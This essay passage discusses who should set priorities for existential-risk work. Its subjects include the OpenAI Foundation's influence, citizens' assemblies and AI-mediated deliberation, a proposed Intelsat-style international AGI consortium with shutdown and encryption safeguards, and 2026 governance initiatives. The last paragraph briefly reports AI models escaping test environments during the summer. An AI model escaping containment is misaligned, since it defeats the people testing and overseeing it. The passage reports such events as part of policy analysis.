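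The scientists whom the foundation backed seem to have been mostly right about the treatment. This supports the case for private priorities, because there would have been much less research without the foundation's money. But it doesn't answer Kochi's complaint about reviewers. When nearly all the experts in a field depend on one donor, outsiders will struggle to tell which treatments they are right about. The World Health Organization was a useful check because it had its own experts and could withhold its recommendation until the evidence improved.

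Research on catastrophic risks from AI and biology is a small field, so it could develop the same problem. SecureBio's detection work already depends heavily on two funders, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation. As the Foundation's spending grows, it will often be funding the people best qualified to review its grants. No international body recommends defences against AI the way the World Health Organization recommends malaria treatments.

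The malaria dispute also arose without the conflict of interest that troubles OpenAI's critics. Microsoft played no part in causing malaria, and Bill Gates's fortune did not depend on which treatment health workers gave to babies. If scientists resented a donor with no financial stake in the answer, they have more reason to be wary of the OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment rises and falls with the value of the company whose products they study.

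### A funder without a stake in OpenAI

Ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced a joint effort called Humanity AI in October 2025. They plan to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, which is a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in its first year. None of them controls a frontier developer, so they could fund a study that led regulators to block OpenAI's next model without much effect on their own programmes.

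Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Research on AI and the concentration of power could fit under democracy, so it could fill the most awkward gap in the OpenAI Foundation's list. But neither nuclear war nor pandemics has its own area. Independence from OpenAI removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make a funder more likely to choose the largest risks. It also doesn't answer Saunders-Hastings's objection, because the public doesn't elect the boards of these ten foundations or OpenAI's board.

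## Giving the public a say in which risks come first

Most of the people the OpenAI Foundation wants to protect had no part in choosing its four areas. Some researchers think the public should help decide which existential risks come first, and AI that can summarise thousands of opinions may make this easier. In a British experiment, an AI mediator helped small groups agree on political questions. In other exercises, the public suggested rules for AI models. But researchers or companies chose the questions, and nobody had to act on the answers.

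### The case for wider judgement

Cremer and Kemp made the case for this in *Democratising Risk*, which they first published in 2021. As they describe it, the most influential approach to existential risk rests on three beliefs:

- *Transhumanism.* It would be valuable for people to develop into beings with longer lives and greater abilities.
- *Total utilitarianism.* The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, no matter whose it is.
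- *Strong longtermism.* In some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

They call this combination "techno-utopian" and doubt that many people share it. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

Such beliefs affect what people do about a risk as well as how they define it. Ord, who ranks AI as the largest existential risk, recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Someone who agreed with his ranking but cared less about reaching a high-tech future might recommend delaying or stopping its development instead.

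Ord suggests that humanity should postpone disputes about values, first making itself safe and then reflecting for a long time on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people want to avoid extinction, but they reply that people can't identify threats to a good future without some idea of what a good future is.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make the related complaint that a calculation can look neutral while favouring one view of ethics. It can easily multiply a small chance of extinction by trillions of future lives, but it has no obvious place for dignity or justice. Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, which wants companies and governments to answer for how they use AI. They would rather begin with people's rights and concrete harms, which is also a choice of values that someone has to make.

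Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for letting more people choose. Everyone has a stake in humanity's future, a diverse group should make fewer mistakes, and ordinary people will refuse extreme measures if they have to suffer the consequences. For example, Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a devastating weapon. Officials might welcome that power, but voters might reject it because they would have to wear the tags. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider policies on existential risk, and the wider public to approve them before they take effect.

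The argument about mistakes draws on work by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page. A formula that Page uses shows how diversity can help when people estimate a number. If the group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 10. Three specialists with similar training answer 14, 15 and 16. Their average is 15, so the group's squared error is 25. Three less knowledgeable people answer 2, 9 and 22. Two of them are further off than any of the specialists, but their average is 11 and the group's squared error is only 1, because their mistakes mostly cancel out.

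Mistakes don't cancel if nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Hong and Page's model also assumes that a group's members agree on what counts as a good solution, and people with different values often don't. The argument from accuracy therefore applies mostly to questions of fact, which specialists usually know more about. The argument from fairness is stronger because it concerns values, on which specialists have no particular authority.

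### Expertise, secrecy and urgency

Some critics doubt that the public's mistakes would cancel out. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that people play down catastrophic, irreversible risks because they have no experience of them. Politicians have little reason to correct this mistake, since they are unlikely to face scrutiny for ignoring an exotic danger.

Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They cite surveys that show little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action against climate catastrophe. American voters seem to take AI's risks seriously too. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 voters polled in July 2023 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Implications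 for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports that voters and AI experts described AI's risks similarly, and that both groups considered existential risks unlikely but very harmful.

However, people who tell a pollster that something should be a priority don't have to take money away from something else, as they would if they were dividing a budget. Some critics expect a representative assembly to spend less on AI and engineered viruses than specialists do. Others think a majority would rarely back a cause that few people have heard of, so a private donor may be better at finding neglected ones. A small trial could test these predictions.

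Specialists have blind spots too. Around 2000, some physicists planning new particle colliders assessed the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to calling such a chance low enough without comparing it with a threshold set beforehand. If six billion people would die, even a chance of one in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and few laboratories would run an experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. Physicists can estimate the chance, but they aren't trained to judge how large a chance everyone else should accept.

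Secrecy is a harder problem because some facts about engineered pathogens are too dangerous to publish. A commenter on Cremer's post about the paper said that people shouldn't spread some ideas, such as methods for making bioweapons. Citizens can decide how much to spend on masks and vaccines without knowing how to make a virus. But they would have to trust a summary from people who do know, and whoever writes it could steer the decision. A second group of specialists, chosen by someone else, could check the summary.

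Public deliberation can also be slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the system that allocates donated kidneys. The old system considered little besides time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. The new one weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years, which is far too long for consulting the public during an outbreak.

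This is a good reason to delegate emergency decisions, but not to exclude the public from setting priorities, which people can do years in advance. Cremer and Kemp also warn that emergencies give leaders an excuse to keep power. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers available, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. That is only a correlation, and the countries may have differed in other ways.

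The paper caused a dispute. In her post, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone. One commenter thought the paper was poorly argued because it attempted too much. If the funders were sincere, the scholars' fear was mistaken, but it can still stop people from questioning a donor's priorities.

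### A broader panel of specialists

A more modest reform is to ask a wider range of specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 272 people from 37 countries. They worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society.

The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a world with no further measures against AI's risks and once for one with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

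These five of the 24 risks had the highest average severity without further measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition to build AI quickly | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
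| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The threshold for a "catastrophe" is low here. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Very few such events would threaten humanity's survival. The scores are also so close that their order means little.

The ranking of risks also depends on which question people are asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity.

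The participants thought developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers suffer most from a crash but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. But airlines face mandatory standards and lawsuits, while the equivalents for AI are weak or missing. People who bear the harm and can't enforce a standard have a good claim to some other form of influence. The study didn't cover whether users and the public should help set priorities.

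This panel is much broader than the small field Cremer and Kemp criticise. It put concentration of power, which the OpenAI Foundation's list omits, near the top. But 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. People who volunteer for a survey about AI's risks may also worry about them more than other experts do. And since every risk on the list involved AI, the study can't help a donor choose between funding work on AI risks and funding work on nuclear war.

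### The Habermas Machine

Consulting ordinary people is harder because thousands of them can't all speak in one meeting, and a poll doesn't let them hear one another's reasons. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, published an attempt to solve this in *Science*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. It worked as follows:

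1. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model read each person's opinion and predicted how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to find the most widely acceptable drafts. The members then ranked these themselves.
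5. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their comments to produce revised statements in the same way.

The whole process took about 15 minutes for each question. The researchers had trained both models on the choices of earlier participants.

The simulated election did the most to make the statements popular. Suppose five people rank three drafts about a town's flood defences. Draft A calls for a high wall, B for a low one and C for no wall. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B would win a vote against either. The researchers used the Schulze method, which always selects a draft that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one vote, if there is one.

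A different rule could produce a different winner. An earlier version of the system used several, including one based only on the views of the person who disliked a statement most. By choosing the rule, the researchers therefore determined how much weight a minority gets.

According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at a little over 56%, a modest lead since 50% would be a tie. But the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

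Tessler and his co-authors reported that groups were also less divided afterwards, while groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. The Guardian reported that agreement rose by an average of eight percentage points. The researchers replicated their findings with a demographically representative sample of people in Britain.

The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, but after processing the criticisms it tended to give minorities too much weight. A small group with strong feelings might welcome this, but other members would have reason to complain, especially if nobody had told them about it.

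Later work has mostly examined whether people would accept such a mediator and whether agreement is the right goal. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. Those who already distrusted AI were especially reluctant. The participants judged the idea without seeing what a mediator could write, so some might change their minds after trying one. But people who refuse to take part won't try one, and a process without AI's critics would be less representative.

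*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises Volpe's objection that a system designed to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. A critic in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Both points matter for ranking risks. A group could easily approve a statement that pandemics, nuclear war and AI all deserve attention, and still not know which should get the next million dollars.

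Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. It proposes that each person delegate the discussion to an AI representative. This would save time, but people would lose the main benefit of deliberation if they never heard the arguments that might have changed their minds.

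Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots, so an assembly doesn't have to depend on Google for its mediator.

### Public input into a model's rules

The groups that used the Habermas Machine advised nobody, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to give public opinion a practical effect by using it to train a model. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. A model compares possible answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer then trains the model to prefer such answers.

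About 1,000 American adults helped write a new list of principles on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support from people who otherwise disagreed, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities.

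Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were also similar, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So public input changed the model's behaviour a little, in a direction that most people would welcome.

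Anthropic kept the final say, and it didn't replace its own constitution with the public one. The public's model was an experiment. In 2024 the company added a principle about disability from the project to the constitution of Claude 3, its next generation of models. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a similar exercise in which more than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, the company adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. Publishing the suggestions it turned down was good practice because it let outsiders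 judge the reasons, but participants couldn't overrule the company's decisions.

Both exercises were about how a chatbot should talk to people. Neither company asked how much computing power to spend on safety research, which organisations should get a powerful model, or whether to delay a release. Those decisions affect existential risk much more and also cost the companies more.

### Himmelreich's objections

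The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes most proposals of this kind. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", published in the journal *AI & Society*, he gives five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- Most uses of AI don't need special permission from the public, because they don't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
- Wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators.
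- It uses a lot of time and money, and this burden can itself be unfair.
- Participants may overlook important moral problems.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people hope it will correct.

He would prefer to make the agencies that already govern more democratic.

These objections are persuasive about everyday software. A company shouldn't have to convene an assembly to improve its spelling checker. They are weaker when the question is which dangers to humanity come first, because a decision that affects everyone's chance of survival needs some public justification. An assembly also wouldn't duplicate much. National legislatures decide for their own countries and foundations decide for themselves, but no existing institution decides how the world divides its efforts among existential risks.

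The objections about cost and moral oversight still apply. A randomly chosen assembly reduces the cost because it involves a few hundred people instead of millions, and organisers can pay them for their time. Moral oversight is harder to address, because any group can be short-sighted, but publishing the assembly's reasons would at least let outsiders point out what it missed.

Himmelreich's alternative should also have a role, because an elected government can regulate a developer, which an assembly can't do alone. But an election combines hundreds of issues in one vote, so its result shows very little about how citizens would divide money between pandemics and nuclear war. An assembly could advise a regulator on that narrower question.

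### Who sets the question and who is missing

Organisers can limit what an assembly decides before it meets. In 2019 the French government asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030, compared with 1990, in a socially just way. They could propose almost any measure, but the government had already chosen the target. Similarly, an assembly that may only divide money among harms from AI can't assign any to asteroids or nuclear war.

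The French citizens produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three and the government later weakened many others. When the citizens graded the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. An Irish assembly fared better. Its 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and the government put the question to a binding referendum, in which 66% of voters agreed. The Irish assembly was also only advisory, but politicians couldn't quietly weaken the result of a public vote.

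A representative national sample is also a poor sample of humanity. The members of the public who helped write Anthropic's experimental constitution were all Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. A worldwide lottery is possible. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on the climate used one to choose 100 members, and provided interpreters and local hosts to help them take part. In a perfectly proportional group of that size, about 17 members would come from India, four from the United States and none from most countries.

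People who haven't been born yet can't join any sample. A commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper never mentioned this difficulty, which is serious because future people have the most to lose from extinction. Some members of the sample could speak for future people. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, officials asked some residents to imagine living in 2060 before they discussed the town's plans, and these residents favoured more far-sighted policies than people who spoke for themselves. This seems worth copying, although people imagining life in 2060 still hold present-day opinions.

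Companies, foundations and panels of specialists represent future people no better than a sample of the public does. The sample should be compared with these alternatives, and if it is carefully chosen, it will usually include more kinds of people than a board of directors does.

### An assembly with a fixed budget

Suppose a fund has $40 million and is considering three programmes that cost $20 million each. It invites 200 people, chosen by a worldwide lottery, to decide which two to pay for. Specialists estimate how much each programme would reduce the chance of a recoverable global catastrophe and the chance of extinction. The 200 people decide how many times worse extinction would be, a number called *w*. If a programme reduces the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by *c* and the chance of extinction by *e*, its score is *c* + *w* × *e*. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical,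 and the reductions are in chances per million.

| Programme | Reduction in chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Reduction in chance of extinction (*e*) | Score if *w* = 5 | Score if *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines between nuclear powers | 60 | 1 | 65 | 160 |
| Early warning of pandemics | 45 | 3 | 60 | 345 |
| Alignment research | 10 | 6 | 40 | 610 |

Members who consider extinction five times worse should fund the hotlines and early warning, while those who consider it 100 times worse should fund alignment research and early warning. With these numbers, early warning would be among the top two for any value of *w*. An assembly could approve such a programme first and save its time for the programmes its members disagree about.

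Someone has to combine the members' values of *w*. The median would be safer than the average, as with draft forecasts, because no member could gain much by exaggerating.

The work could be divided like this:

| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which risks to consider | Members, after hearing suggestions from specialists and the public |
| How likely each risk is and how much a programme would reduce it | Specialists, including some who disagree |
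| How much worse extinction is than a recoverable catastrophe | Members |
| How much to spend on a risk when specialists disagree about it | Members |
| How much to keep back for emergencies | Members |
| Which laboratory or team gets the money | Specialists |
| Which details are too dangerous to share | Specialists, with a second group checking them |

The line between values and facts wouldn't always be this clear. A specialist who reports one estimate instead of a range decides how much uncertainty the members see. No one can yet estimate with any confidence how much alignment research affects the risk of extinction, so the members should see what happens to the ranking when the estimated effect is ten times smaller.

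AI could help members from different countries understand one another. It could also explain the estimates and immediately show how changing *w* affects the result. The assembly should be able to choose its own mediator and compare summaries by models from rival companies, particularly if one of those companies would benefit from the decision.

Another lottery would produce a somewhat different assembly. If 60% of eligible people preferred alignment research to the hotlines, the share in an assembly of 200 would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a majority of the assembly would almost certainly prefer it too. If only 52% preferred it, the assembly could easily have a majority for the hotlines by chance. After a narrow vote, the fund could split the money between the two programmes instead of treating the result as humanity's preference.

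The French assembly cost more than €5 million, which is over a tenth of this fund's money but well under 1% of the annual budget of a foundation that gives away $1 billion a year. Such a foundation could begin by letting an assembly divide a tenth of its annual budget, and promise in advance to follow the result.

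## Proposals for a publicly run international AI project

Governments, unlike citizens' assemblies, have authority over frontier developers. Some researchers want governments to use that authority together, either to build the most capable AI themselves and apply it to shared dangers, or to supervise the companies that build it. These researchers have written detailed plans for a joint project to build the AI, while governments have mostly discussed supervision.

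### Three designs

People who want a shared laboratory often point to CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, which twelve states founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. An AI laboratory on this model would employ its own researchers, whom its members could ask to work on vaccines or alignment, but it would have no authority over companies.

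CERN publishes its results, and in 1993 it put the software behind the World Wide Web in the public domain. An AI laboratory couldn't always be so open, because anyone who downloaded a powerful model could remove its safeguards and use it for an attack.

A consortium with exclusive rights would have much more power. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops a similar idea in detail and includes a draft treaty. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought presents the plan as work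 in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The third model is Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The table's first and last columns describe the real organisations, and the middle one describes Forethought's plan.

| | CERN | Consortium with exclusive rights | Intelsat in its early years |
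|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European states | Nine founding countries; other countries and large companies may buy in | The US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, then many others |
| Votes | One per country | By ownership, with 52% for the US | By use, with 60.1% for the US at first |
| Funding | Contributions based on national income | Members' investments | Members' investments and charges for use |
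| Access to results | Open publication | Full for founders, restricted for countries that follow the rules | Satellite service and technical data for all members |
| Power over firms | None | Members ban frontier training outside the project | Firms compete for contracts; members rule out rival satellite systems |

Forethought based its consortium on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The main difference is the ban, under which a company in a member country could legally train a frontier model only by working for the project. Intelsat's early members had to accept a single satellite system, but a telephone company could still lay a cable under the Atlantic.

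### How Intelsat divided power

In the early 1960s, the US had a large enough technical lead to build a satellite network alone. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build one, mostly to serve rich countries. The US government preferred a network that would also reach poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other nations, and two years later the first members signed an interim agreement.

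Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the terms of membership in Intelsat, whose system COMSAT managed. Members invested money and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they received a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and contracts for their own firms if the price and quality were competitive.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. This favoured the US, which began with 60.1% of the votes. A limit on the total votes of later members kept its share from falling below 50.5%.

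Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5%, rather than just a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the US also needed at least 4% from Europe. But if the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites. The US could then go ahead with just those three allies, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, though everyone knew the US would win if they failed to agree.

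In return for early control, the US promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when the Europeans expected to be in a stronger position. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and ended COMSAT's management role by 1979. By then the US had what it most wanted, which was a system that used its preferred type of satellite and had reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

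### What a country that leads in AI might accept

Intelsat's history suggests that a country with a large lead will share control if it can make the early decisions largely by itself. The same bargain could appeal to the US in AI, although Intelsat's formula for allocating votes would not suit AI. According to The Next Web (2026), a UN scientific panel found that the US controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If votes were allocated by computing power, all other countries together would hold about 10%.

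Under Intelsat's rule, the US would then need another 12.5% for an important decision. It couldn't get this without China's votes, even if every other country agreed. If China stayed out, the US would have 75/85, or 88%, of the votes. The other countries would have 12%, so no important decision could pass until the requirement fell after 60 days.

Forethought's proposal avoids this by fixing the shares in advance. The US would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would together own 15%. Countries that stop training frontier models would share 10%, and anyone else the project approves could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

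A detail such as how votes are counted could give the US a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the US share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. Only the rule about founders would then restrain the US.

A promise to renegotiate would also protect partner countries less in AI than it did with Intelsat. Forethought's proposed treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. In the 1970s the US still needed other countries to use Intelsat and build ground stations, but a country in control of superintelligence might need nothing from its partners. Partner countries would be wiser to secure safeguards before the system exists, while the US still depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips.

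Forethought proposes two such safeguards. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the US. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run a complete model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures could stop the US from taking the AI for itself, unless it found a way around them on its own territory. But they wouldn't help a partner that wanted the project to spend more on pandemics. Research priorities aren't among the major decisions Forethought lists, so the US could presumably set them alone.

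### The arguments for a joint project

The argument from legitimacy is that AI affects everyone, but very few countries help govern it. A 2024 UN study, cited by UN News (2025), found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI initiatives, and only seven, all of them rich, belonged to every one. A consortium of nine countries with about 9% of the world's people would do little to correct this. Forethought admits that its proposed founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but doubts that the US would accept a wider one. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would get about 1% of the project without buying shares, and a board seat requires more than 1%.

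Nine governments are still more representative than one company or one government. A UN-run project would have a better claim to speak for everyone, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to end in deadlock.

Supporters also hope to end the race between developers. A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival, whereas a project with no rival could pause for several months. It could also put more of its computing power into defences before developing dangerous abilities. This argument for a monopoly is the one most directly related to existential risk, but it depends on whether China joins. Forethought would encourage China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, but the US would still hold a majority of the shares. If China refused, the race between companies could become a race between two armed blocs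 of states.

Intelsat also had a Soviet rival, launched in 1971, that stayed small. That isn't very reassuring, because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and made few international calls, while China has far more reason to compete in AI.

The third hope is that countries will share the benefits. Forethought would offer even non-members some equity and cheap, restricted access to the project's models if they stopped frontier training, which would give them a reason not to steal the technology or build their own. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. A poor country with no frontier developer would therefore have little choice but to accept, though the terms might still be better than it would get from a company.

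### The arguments against it

An international body could be too slow. CERN's members have decades to plan an accelerator, but AI companies release new models every few months. Intelsat is the best evidence that an international body can move quickly. Its members signed an agreement two years after the US law that led to it, and Intelsat had worldwide coverage five years later. They moved this fast partly because they negotiated in a small group and postponed the hardest questions. The permanent agreement took four years. An AI project that copied Intelsat could start quickly, but countries outside the first group would have to accept decisions they had no part in.

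The cost could also delay a public project. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and it expects the largest run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. By comparison, CERN spends less than 2 billion Swiss francs a year.

The US, as the strongest member, could also capture the project, since its 52% of the votes would let it win every ordinary decision. Forethought replies that the realistic alternative is an AI industry that the US dominates anyway, so partners would gain some influence where they now have almost none. This is a good reason for Canada or Japan to join, but a weaker reason for everyone else to welcome the project, since nine governments might agree on terms that suit only them.

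Security is harder to assess. A single project would hold the most valuable models in the world, and people from nine countries would have access to its technology. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. But a thief today can choose among several companies. Suppose there are five, each with a 4% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. A single project with a 10% chance would be safer by this measure, though its models would be more powerful, so each theft could do more harm.

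A single centre of power is dangerous even without theft, because a national leader who gained control of it could use it to seize power. Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would guard against this better than one government, because each member would demand protection from the others. This is plausible as long as the members stay democratic.

Another, less dramatic problem is that no rival with comparable AI could correct the project's mistakes, such as wrongly deciding that engineered viruses weren't worth much attention. A monopoly is therefore easier to defend for dangerous training runs than for research on protection, which many laboratories should do separately.

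### What governments did in 2026

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. More could join later, and in October IPS Journal put the group at Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify that everyone follows them, and convene states when AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

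Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and doesn't build reactors. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would also prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but would accept another form so that nobody rejects it just because of the UN link. He was probably thinking of President Trump. The US and China, which together have about 90% of the leading computing power, did not sign.

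Two days later, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Apart from government representatives, the scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal that no women and nobody from civil society spoke. She also thought the Council's peace and security mandate was too narrow to cover all of AI's dangers.

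The OECD official drew the opposite conclusion from Kratsios's remark. She wants an agency with its own technical experts, who would give governments the understanding they lack. Their assessments could pass by "consensus minus one", the rule the OECD uses for reports on bribery, so that no single country could block a report. This seems useful for a body whose most important subjects would be the US and China. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* raises a different objection, that a single agency would have too broad a task and members with incompatible aims. It recommends separate AI programmes within existing UN agencies. That would suit health or farming better than inspecting frontier developers, which no existing UN agency does.

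The US and China have preferred bilateral talks. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides would compare methods of testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

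After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both countries kept to this, it would reduce the danger that a faulty system starts a nuclear war. But Bessent described a conversation, and neither side has explained how the other could check its compliance. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, reporting that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

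On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that can't be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries called voluntary measures inadequate and asked for an international oversight body, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. They also wanted developers to disconnect dangerous models from outside networks during tests. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, regarded the summer's escapes from test environments as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat.

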